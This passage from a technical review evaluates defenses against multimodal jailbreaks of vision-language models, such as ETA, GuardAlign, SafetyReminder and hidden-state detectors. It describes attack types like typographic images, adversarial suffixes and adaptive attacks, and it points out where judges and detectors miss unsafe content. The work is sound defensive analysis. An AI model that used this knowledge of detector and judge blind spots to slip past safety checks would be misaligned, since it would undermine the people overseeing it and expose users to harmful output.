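Taken literally, this formula can change attention weights enormously. Suppose a prefix token has a score of 1 and the vectors have a length of $d_k = 128$. The unscaled product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is then $\sqrt{128} \approx 11.3$, so the new score is $1 + 1.2 \times 11.3 \approx 14.6$. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so the token's weight relative to unchanged tokens grows by a factor of about 790,000.

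Zhu and colleagues call $m_{ij}$ a mask, which usually means its values are 0 or 1. If $m_{ij}$ is 1, the new score would be only 2.2. The tested values of $\gamma$, from 1.05 to 1.25, suggest a third possibility, that the program multiplies the original score by $\gamma$. The table shows each version for 20 prefix tokens with a score of 1 and 600 other tokens with a score of 0.

| Version of the calibration | New score | Relative weight multiplied by | Share of attention on the prefix |
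|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 8.3% |
| score times $\gamma$ | 1.2 | 1.2 | 10.0% |
| mask of 0 or 1 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 23.1% |
| formula as printed | 14.6 | about 790,000 | over 99.99% |

With the formula as printed, the request's tokens would attend almost only to the prefix in the affected parts of the model. That is hard to reconcile with GuardAlign's results, in which LLaVA-1.5-7B kept its accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures, so the experiments probably used a milder version of the formula.

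Another limitation is that the calibration strengthens only positive scores, although softmax depends on the differences between scores, not their signs. If the prefix tokens score −1 and all other tokens score −3, each prefix token already gets about seven times the weight of any other token, but GuardAlign would leave its score unchanged. Adding a positive constant to every prefix score would strengthen the prefix whether its scores are positive or negative.

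### The calibration doesn't act on the answer's tokens

A more serious problem is that the formula changes only the attention from the request to the prefix. Zhu and colleagues define the affected tokens as those that contain the user's query or request. This excludes the answer's tokens, so the calibration doesn't directly increase attention from the answer to the prefix.

It can still help indirectly, because the request's tokens may absorb more of the safety instruction and the answer's tokens can then pick it up by attending to the request. But the request also receives less attention as the answer grows, so the formula doesn't support the claim that the safety mechanism stays active "regardless of generation length". The paper reports no test that varies the length of the answer. It does show that prefix attention stays stable across layers with the calibration, but the method is designed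 to increase that attention, and the plot again covers depth rather than answer length.

Extending the calibration to the answer would be simple. With a mask of 0 or 1 and a score of 1, the calibration multiplies the prefix's relative weight by 3.3. In the earlier example with 1,600 other tokens, this would raise the prefix's share from 6% to 17%, slightly above the 14% it had at the start.

However, increasing attention might restore less of the model's safety than removing the competing text. Chen and colleagues identified a small group of attention heads that respond strongly to unsafe passages, mostly between 40% and 70% of the way through the network. Multiplying these heads' attention to the unsafe passage by eight raised detection by 6.4 percentage points, while removing the surrounding text raised it by about 22 points. Multiplying attention by eight in randomly chosen heads had almost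 no effect, so where a defense strengthens attention clearly matters. This gives some support to GuardAlign's focus on the middle layers.

### How much does the calibration add?

On SPA-VL, LLaVA-1.5-7B had a USR of 32.12% with the calibrated prefix alone and 30.94% with ETA's plain prefill. The plain prefill, the simpler method, gave about three fewer unsafe answers out of 265.

This isn't a controlled comparison, because the two defenses use different prefixes and probably apply them to different requests. Without a detector, GuardAlign presumably adds its prefix to every request, while ETA normally intervenes only after its checks.

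Zhu and colleagues don't report results for the same prefix without calibration, so the drop from 46.04% to 32.12% may come entirely from the prefix's wording.

Their test of different calibration strengths doesn't fill this gap, because it has no setting with the calibration switched off. As $\gamma$ rose from 1.05 to 1.25, the USR of the complete method stayed between 10.31% and 10.63%. That difference is less than one answer out of 265, which would be possible only if the rates are averages over several runs. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the method is not sensitive to the exact strength, but the result would look much the same if the calibration had little effect at any strength.

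### Inserting reminders during the answer

A defense can also insert new safety text near where the model is writing. This avoids the problem of distance and increases the total attention on safety tokens. Repeating the 20-token prefix after every 250 tokens would give five copies after 1,000 tokens, including the original. In the worked example, they would receive $500/2{,}100$, or 24%, of the attention, compared with 6% for one copy. But the repeated instructions might interrupt a harmless answer or turn it into a refusal.

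SafetyReminder limits this risk by keeping a reminder only when it detects danger:

1. After every 16 tokens of the answer, it temporarily adds a soft prompt of four learned vectors. They take the place of word embeddings but don't have to correspond to any words.
2. A small classifier reads the model's internal state and estimates whether the content is harmful.
3. If its score is above 0.8, the soft prompt stays in the answer and steers the model toward a refusal. Otherwise, the defense removes it and the model continues as before.

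Tang and colleagues trained the soft prompt on 256 harmful and 256 harmless examples, without changing the vision-language model's weights. They cut each answer off partway through and trained the soft prompt to make the model refuse if the beginning was harmful and continue normally if it was harmless. Ordinary safety training may not include this practice in refusing after an answer has started to become harmful.

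The training minimizes $L = L_{\text{gen}} + 0.05\,L_{\text{cls}}$. The first term rewards the right continuation, and the second makes harmful and harmless content easier for the classifier to tell apart. On four sets of attacks, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave harmful answers in 78.4% of cases without a defense. Training with only the second term lowered this to 74.7%, so making harm easier to detect in the model's internal state was not enough to make the model refuse. Training with only the first term lowered the rate to 19.7%, and training with both lowered it to 6.2%.

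Tang and colleagues found that the model's internal states for harmful and harmless prompts became easy to separate again after they inserted the soft prompt, and they conclude that the soft prompt reactivates the model's safety awareness. But the training explicitly rewards this separation, so the result is partly built into the method.

The table compares SafetyReminder with two defenses that act on the input. Self-Reminder adds a plain-text safety reminder to the user's request, while DRO uses a learned soft prompt. Tang and colleagues call their measure attack success rate, but it relies on a judge model, Llama Guard 3, so it is a USR as defined here. The average covers the four listed tests and two other attacks.

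| Model | Defense | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | SPA-VL | Noise image | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | none | 74.9% | 58.2% | 45.6% | 86.6% | 76.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Self-Reminder | 72.0% | 50.0% | 9.8% | 85.2% | 60.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | DRO | 69.7% | 47.0% | 18.1% | 83.2% | 62.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | SafetyReminder | 2.6% | 12.7% | 1.5% | 4.4% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | none | 26.6% | 13.2% | 1.5% | 97.4% | 50.0% |
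| Qwen2-VL-7B | Self-Reminder | 4.6% | 1.0% | 0.4% | 95.4% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | DRO | 23.4% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 97.0% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | SafetyReminder | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.4% | 8.0% | 4.7% |

The advantage is clearest against noise images, where both input defenses barely help. Tang and colleagues suggest that an attack is easier to detect once harmful content starts to appear in the answer. But on Qwen2-VL-7B, Self-Reminder works about as well as SafetyReminder on MM-SafetyBench and SPA-VL. A short text in the input may be enough for a model with stronger safety training, as long as the attacker doesn't optimize the image.

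The timing of the reminder probably matters, but the comparison doesn't isolate it. Unlike Self-Reminder, SafetyReminder both acts during the answer and uses learned vectors. DRO also uses learned vectors, which makes timing a more likely explanation, but it is trained with a different objective. Inserting a plain sentence into the answer at the same points would help settle the question. The SPA-VL test also favors SafetyReminder, because the soft prompt's harmful training examples came from the same dataset.

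SafetyReminder had little effect on harmless requests. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 27.9 on MM-Vet without a defense and 28.0 with SafetyReminder, while its refusal rate rose from 2.3% to 3.7%. Qwen2-VL-7B's refusal rate rose from 3.7% to 4.1%. Checking every 16 tokens also takes time, because it adds at least one pass through the model for every 16 ordinary ones, or about 6% more passes. Tang and colleagues found that checking less often made the defense less effective.

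These tests show that a reminder can stop an answer that has already turned harmful. But all the answers were limited to 256 tokens, so the tests don't cover responses of several pages or long reasoning.

### Which remedies need access to the model's internals?

On a hosted model, the choice of remedy depends on what the provider allows.

| Remedy | What the defender must be able to do | Access to internals |
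|---|---|---|
| Safety text in the input | send text to the model | no |
| Response prefill | have the model continue a partly written answer | no |
| Plain-text reminder during the answer | pause the answer, add text and have the model continue | no |
| ETA's sentence search | generate several continuations and score them with another model | no |
| Separate checks of short sections | read the output and run a safety classifier | no |
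| SafetyReminder | read internal states and insert learned vectors | yes |
| GuardAlign's calibration | change attention scores while the model runs | yes |

When a classifier checks an answer in short sections, harmful content is less diluted, because a harmful paragraph makes up more of a section than of the whole answer. Chen and colleagues report that dividing texts this way improved the average performance of six classifiers by 22% on five benchmarks, including one with outputs from reasoning models. Adjusting the classifiers' attention, a more complex method that requires changes inside them, improved it by 13%.

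A service could combine such checks with plain-text reminders by checking each section as it is generated and adding a reminder before continuing only if the section looked unsafe. This would resemble SafetyReminder without requiring access to internal states, but it would need its own test because a plain sentence may steer the model less reliably than learned vectors.

If a service displays each word immediately, a reminder can't remove harmful text that has already appeared. With SafetyReminder, up to 16 tokens can reach the user before the first check, and more if the classifier doesn't flag the response then. Holding back each section until it passes a check would avoid this but slightly delay the output.

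## How well do these defenses hold up in tests?

In their developers' tests, ETA and GuardAlign prevent most of the unsafe answers a vision-language model would otherwise give. Zhu and colleagues compare both on seven models with ECSO, the defense that answers again from a caption. The table shows the unsafe response rate (USR) for the older LLaVA-1.5-7B and the newer Llama 3.2 Vision 11B.

| Model | Test | No defense | ECSO | ETA | GuardAlign |
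|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | SPA-VL | 46.04% | 23.40% | 16.98% | 10.31% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | MM-SafetyBench | 40.46% | 15.89% | 15.83% | 9.65% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | FigStep | 58.60% | 37.40% | 7.80% | 3.40% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | FigStep with suffix | 62.00% | 59.00% | 22.60% | 15.30% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Combined attack | 97.50% | 95.00% | 22.50% | 15.00% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | SPA-VL | 7.17% | 6.58% | 2.64% | 1.25% |
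| Llama 3.2 Vision | MM-SafetyBench | 19.17% | 16.78% | 3.99% | 2.28% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | FigStep | 41.60% | 35.20% | 8.20% | 3.50% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | FigStep with suffix | 44.00% | 33.50% | 3.20% | 3.00% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | Combined attack | 15.00% | 13.50% | 7.50% | 3.50% |

On SPA-VL, ETA removes about 63% of the unsafe answers from both LLaVA and Llama. LLaVA gives 77 fewer unsafe answers out of 265 total answers, but Llama gives only 12 fewer because it gave just 19 without ETA. GuardAlign removes about 18 more than ETA on LLaVA and about 4 more on Llama, though the difference on Llama could easily be chance.

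GuardAlign has the lowest USR in all 35 combinations of model and test, which is unlikely to be due to chance. ETA usually has a lower USR than ECSO, but on FigStep with LLaVA-1.5-13B, the USR was 22.60% with ETA and 15.00% with ECSO.

However, the rates for ETA match those in Ding and colleagues' paper to the last digit, for every model and test. ETA samples its candidate sentences at random, so a new run would almost never give all the same numbers. Zhu and colleagues must have run ETA to measure its running time, but they seem to have copied its unsafe rates, so their paper is not an independent replication of ETA. Differences in settings, such as the maximum answer length, could also explain part of GuardAlign's advantage.

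Safety fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, can achieve similar results. A fine-tuned version of LLaVA-1.5-7B had a USR of 12.96% on SPA-VL without any other defense, compared with 16.98% for ETA. Adding GuardAlign to the fine-tuned model lowered the rate to 9.37%, which is only about 2 or 3 fewer unsafe answers than with GuardAlign on the ordinary model.

### Why scores on harmless benchmarks barely move

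The next table gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores on four sets of harmless questions. The last column is for a version fine-tuned on VLGuard, a safety dataset by Zong and colleagues.

| Benchmark | No defense | ECSO | ETA | GuardAlign | Fine-tuned on VLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 64.60 | 63.83 | 64.69 | 65.68 | 63.32 |
| ScienceQA | 69.51 | 69.36 | 69.51 | 70.23 | 67.33 |
| TextVQA | 58.20 | 58.15 | 58.15 | 58.95 | 55.99 |
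| VQAv2 | 78.51 | 78.39 | 78.51 | 79.21 | 76.87 |

ETA's scores hardly change because it rarely intervenes on these questions. On TextVQA, where the short correct answers suit its reward model, only 0.34% of questions failed both checks.

Ding and colleagues also tested six models on MMMU-Pro, a harder benchmark with questions from many academic subjects. All 12 scores stayed the same to two decimal places. This suggests that ETA doesn't make models worse at answering ordinary questions, but the test doesn't measure how useful the answers are when ETA does intervene.

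GuardAlign's scores rise by 0.7 to 1.1 points. Zhu and colleagues suggest that masking removes misleading parts of the image and that the attention calibration keeps the model focused on the question. They don't test the two components separately on these benchmarks, so the cause is unclear. The 13B model scored exactly 296.07 on the reasoning half of MME, another general benchmark, both with and without GuardAlign. This is surprising, because adding a prefix to every request would normally change at least a few answers.

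A better test of over-refusal would use harmless requests that look dangerous. XSTest has 250 such text-only requests, alongside 200 unsafe ones. A version with pictures could show the kitchen knives and drain cleaner from the earlier examples. On such a set, ETA's checks and GuardAlign's mask would probably act far more often than on TextVQA.

Both teams also had GPT-4-Turbo compare pairs of answers and choose the more helpful one. ETA's answer won or tied in 96.6% of comparisons with the undefended LLaVA-1.5-7B, and GuardAlign's did in 93.6%. This measure favors defenses that change little, since an exact copy of the undefended model's answer should always tie.

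The advantage over fine-tuning is much smaller. GuardAlign won or tied 53.2% of comparisons with the model fine-tuned on VLGuard and lost the other 46.8%. If more than 6.4% were ties, it lost more often than it won. ETA won or tied 54.6%, and Ding and colleagues report that it won more often than it lost.

### What the attack success rate counts as a refusal

The attack success rate (ASR) depends only on whether an answer contains a refusal phrase. One of these phrases is "as an ai", so every answer that opens with ETA's prefill probably counts as a refusal, whatever comes next.

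Other entries on the list, such as "illegal", "legally" and "positivity", cause the same problem even without a prefix. A harmful answer that mentions that the activity is illegal counts as a refusal. A safe answer is also miscounted, as a successful attack, if it contains none of the listed phrases.

These errors can be large. When Ding and colleagues added their suffix to the text-only questions of AdvBench, the undefended LLaVA-1.5-7B had a USR of 98.85% but an ASR of 41.73%. The judge model therefore rated at least 57% of the answers unsafe even though they contained a refusal phrase. On MM-SafetyBench, the ASR was instead higher than the USR, at 84.46% compared with 40.46%.

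GuardAlign's prefix recommends the same opening, "As an AI assistant", but doesn't force the model to use it. On SPA-VL, LLaVA-1.5-7B had an ASR of 32.71% with GuardAlign, so at least 32% of its answers did not begin that way. The option to skip the opening may also explain how the model keeps its accuracy on TextVQA, where those words could make a correct one-word answer wrong.

Both teams acknowledge that phrase matching can misclassify answers, and they use USR as their main measure. USR is better, but it also has problems.

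### How much depends on the judge

The judge for every USR in the first table is MD-Judge, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. Both teams chose it because it was more accurate than GPT-4o, Llama Guard and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on safety datasets such as HarmBench. They don't report how often its verdicts match human judgments of answers from vision-language models.

MD-Judge is a text model, so it presumably doesn't process the image. It can still recognize instructions for making a weapon, but it may miss an answer that is harmful only because of the image.

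Tang et al. and Yang et al. also tested the undefended LLaVA-1.5-7B, with different judges. Their results show how much the measured rate can vary between studies.

| Test | MD-Judge (Ding and colleagues) | Llama Guard 3 (Tang and colleagues) | GPT-4o (Yang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPA-VL | 46.04% | 45.6% | 65.47% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 40.46% | 58.2% | 62.26% |
| FigStep | 58.60% | 74.9% | 78.40% |

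The judge is probably not the only cause, because the studies may also differ in prompts, answer length and test items. But a USR from one study can't serve as a baseline for another.

Using the same judge for every defense makes comparisons fairer, but doesn't remove the problem when rates are very low. Suppose the judge misses 10% of unsafe answers and wrongly labels 1% of safe answers as unsafe. If the true rate is $u$, the measured rate is

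$$0.90\,u + 0.01\,(1-u) = 0.01 + 0.89\,u.$$

For LLaVA on SPA-VL, ETA's measured unsafe rate of 16.98% would then mean a true rate of 18.0%, and GuardAlign's 10.31% would mean 10.5%, so the difference between them would remain. For Llama, GuardAlign's measured 1.25% would mean a true rate of only 0.3%, so most of the answers counted as unsafe would be the judge's mistakes.

The judge's ratings may also depend on the style of an answer. If polite openings lower its harm ratings, it will underestimate harm for the defenses that use them. People could check a sample of answers from each defense to see whether this happens.

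### Rates that don't match the number of test items

A single run on SPA-VL's 265 items would give a whole number of unsafe answers, but none of GuardAlign's rates for the seven models corresponds to one. Its 10.31%, for example, lies between the rates for 27 unsafe answers (10.19%) and 28 (10.57%). ECSO's rate of 6.58% for Llama doesn't correspond to a whole number either.

Averaging several runs could explain such values, but Zhu and colleagues don't mention doing so. With three runs of 265 answers each, 82 unsafe answers out of 795 would give the 10.31% reported for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but no count would give the 11.36% reported for the 13B model. If every model had the same number of runs, no number up to ten fits all seven rates.

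The combined attack has the same problem. Ding and colleagues' rates go up in steps of 2.5 points, as expected for 40 prompts, but GuardAlign's include 6.50% and 14.50%, which aren't multiples of 2.5. Averaging over five runs could produce GuardAlign's rates on this attack, but not its rates on SPA-VL.

The discrepancies may have a harmless cause, such as a different number of runs for each model or answers that the judge couldn't score. They make small differences hard to interpret, especially without error bars or a count of unsafe answers, but they don't show that GuardAlign is ineffective.

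### Attackers who adapt to the defense

Zhu and colleagues also tested attackers who adapt to GuardAlign, using LLaVA-1.5-7B and requests from MM-SafetyBench. There were four such tests.

| Defense | USR without an adaptive attack | USR in the four adaptive tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.46% | 69.09% to 90.30% |
| ETA | 15.83% | 4.27% to 5.93% |
| GuardAlign | 9.65% | 2.15% to 3.65% |

The GuardAlign paper concludes that the defense remains robust when attackers explicitly target it. But both defenses did better against the adaptive attack than against unchanged requests. This should not happen with a strong adaptive attack, because an attacker can leave a request unchanged whenever changing it would make the attack less successful.

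One explanation is that the attack worked on the undefended model but was weak against the defenses, perhaps because it made the images easier to detect. Another is that the tests used different items. Two of the undefended rates, 69.09% and 74.55%, don't match a whole number of items out of MM-SafetyBench's 1,680, but they do match 38 and 41 out of 55. This suggests a much smaller test set, although the rates with GuardAlign don't fit 55 items.

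Either way, the low rates aren't good evidence of robustness. A fair test would use the same items with and without the attack and show that the attack makes the defended model less safe.

### Larger and commercial models

For larger models, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate safety from 0 to 10 instead of using USR. They say unsafe rates "saturate" on these models but don't report the rates. They tested two sizes of InternVL2.5 on three variants of MM-SafetyBench.

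| Model | Scores without a defense | Scores with GuardAlign | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-38B | 7.10, 8.09, 6.78 | 7.45, 8.51, 7.23 | 0.35 to 0.45 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 7.43, 7.22, 6.60 | 8.25, 8.16, 7.58 | 0.82 to 0.98 |

The gains are fairly small for the 38B model and about twice as large for the 78B model. It is hard to tell what they mean for users. If every unsafe answer scored 1 and every safe answer 9, a rise from 7.43 to 8.25 would mean that the unsafe rate fell from about 20% to 9%. But the average could rise just as much if GuardAlign prevented no unsafe answers and GPT-4o only gave the safe ones higher scores for their wording.

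The evidence for commercial models is weaker. Outside users can apply only GuardAlign's detection to them. Detection raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's score on SPA-VL slightly, from 7.36 to 7.41.

All these results for ETA and GuardAlign come from the teams that developed them. Independent replications and tests on models released in 2026 may exist, but this comparison did not include a search for them.

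### Detectors that read hidden states

The vision-language model may represent danger more clearly than CLIP does. It computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token at each layer. The last input token's hidden state can reflect both the image and the request, and it is available before the model writes anything.

Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, use these states without training a classifier. Their method has four steps:

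1. Collect tokens that often occur in refusals and warnings, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "dangerous", and mark them in a vector with one entry for every token in the vocabulary.
2. At each layer, convert the hidden state of the last input token into scores for the whole vocabulary.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between these scores and the vector of refusal tokens.
4. Combine the similarities from the layers that best separate safe from unsafe requests, and flag the input if the result exceeds a threshold.

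Jiang and colleagues needed only six safe and six unsafe examples to find the best layers for LLaVA-1.6-7B, which were 16 to 29. They also found that the refusal signal peaked in later layers when a jailbreak included a generated image than when it used text alone. This fits the earlier evidence that images interfere with learned refusals.

The tests measured detection with AUROC, the probability that a random unsafe input gets a higher score than a random safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For LLaVA, the AUROC was 0.997 on MM-SafetyBench, 0.846 on FigStep's images and 0.868 on XSTest's text.

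The near-perfect result on MM-SafetyBench may overstate the detector's accuracy, because every safe example in the image tests came from MM-Vet. A detector could do well just by telling MM-Vet's ordinary questions apart from requests to list the steps of an activity printed in the image. Some of the 12 examples used to choose the layers also have the same format as the test attacks.

Hua, Li and colleagues (2025) got much lower results for HiddenDetect on similar data in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*. With safe examples from a newer version of MM-Vet, its AUROC was 0.827 on MM-SafetyBench and 0.577 on FigStep, where random guessing would score 0.5. The tests used different selections of items, but the gap suggests the original results depend heavily on the setup.

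### Learning from safe and unsafe examples

Hua and colleagues developed their own detectors, which learn from both safe and malicious examples. They take the last input token's hidden state from a middle layer and train a small network to compress it from about 4,000 numbers to 256. The training makes the compressed versions more similar for examples from the same dataset and less similar between safe and malicious examples.

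One version, KCD, compares the compressed state $z$ with stored examples:

$$s(x) = \lVert z - z^{\text{safe}}_{(50)} \rVert - \lVert z - z^{\text{malicious}}_{(50)} \rVert.$$

Here $z^{\text{safe}}_{(50)}$ is the 50th closest safe example and $z^{\text{malicious}}_{(50)}$ is the 50th closest malicious one. If the input is 0.9 away from the first and 0.4 away from the second, the score is 0.5, so the input is closer to the malicious examples. The other version, MCD, measures the distance to whole datasets and accounts for how widely each one is spread.

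Using both groups helps the detector distinguish a malicious request from a safe but unfamiliar one. JailDAM, an earlier detector based on CLIP embeddings, learns only what safe inputs look like. When Hua and colleagues added unfamiliar safe data, including questions about medical images, JailDAM's AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.71, and its precision, the share of flags that are correct, fell from 95% to 57%.

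### Tests that mix data sources

For their main test, Hua and colleagues combined text and image inputs from several datasets and kept one type of attack out of the training data. They took both safe and unsafe requests from XSTest, so a detector couldn't classify those requests by recognizing the dataset. The table shows their results for LLaVA-1.6-7B. The KCD and MCD results are averages over 20 runs.

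| Detector | Input to the detector | Attacks caught | False positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | CLIP embeddings | 70.6% | 27.1% | 0.789 |
| JailDAM with malicious examples | CLIP embeddings | 93.4% | 24.4% | 0.915 |
| HiddenDetect | hidden states | 79.9% | 16.8% | 0.901 |
| KCD | hidden states | 94.1% | 10.1% | 0.977 |
| MCD | hidden states | 97.2% | 15.2% | 0.986 |

Adding malicious examples to JailDAM's training data raised its AUROC from 0.789 to 0.915, slightly above HiddenDetect's. CLIP embeddings therefore contain more information about danger than a detector trained only on safe data can use. Hidden states still gave the best results when the detector was trained on both safe and malicious examples.

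The test doesn't fully solve the problem of mixed sources. All the safe image inputs came from VizWiz, a set of questions about photographs, and all the malicious ones came from attack datasets, so a detector could still benefit from recognizing an image's source.

Even the best detectors would raise many false alarms at these settings. If 1% of requests were malicious, only about 9% of KCD's flags would be correct. False alarms should be rarer on ordinary traffic, because a quarter of the safe test inputs were XSTest requests written to sound dangerous. An operator can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but will then miss more attacks.

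KCD's false positive rate also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.1 points. Hua and colleagues attribute the variation to training a network with over a million parameters on only 2,000 examples. KCD's average rate was higher on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, at 17.8% for its best layer, but still below HiddenDetect's 37.3%.

Neither KCD nor MCD detected attacks spread over several turns of conversation until training included examples of them. Five to ten examples were enough for nearly perfect detection in that test. This makes the detectors easy to update, but someone first has to notice the new kind of attack.

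KCD adds about 4% to the time the model takes to process an input, and MCD adds about 5.5%. Both require access to the model's hidden states, so they suit companies that run their own models.

### Trained guard models

A guard model is a separate model trained to judge whether content is safe. Hua and colleagues included one for images, LlavaGuard, in a simpler test that used attacks from three datasets and safe inputs from MM-Vet alone. LlavaGuard's AUROC was 0.755, compared with 0.955 for JailDAM and 0.610 for a detector based on VLGuard.

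This comparison favors JailDAM because it learned from other examples in the same safe dataset, while the guard models did not. Hua and colleagues don't list either guard model in their main results for the mixed test, where JailDAM's advantage might have disappeared. Newer guard models may also perform better.

These detection tests do not include the image checks from ETA and GuardAlign, but researchers could use the same mixed data to compare them directly with the other detectors. They would have to leave out the text-only requests and include harmless pictures of weapons, printed instructions and generated scenes among the safe images. They could then measure how many attacks each detector catches at the same false positive rate, to see whether reading hidden states is worth the extra access it requires.
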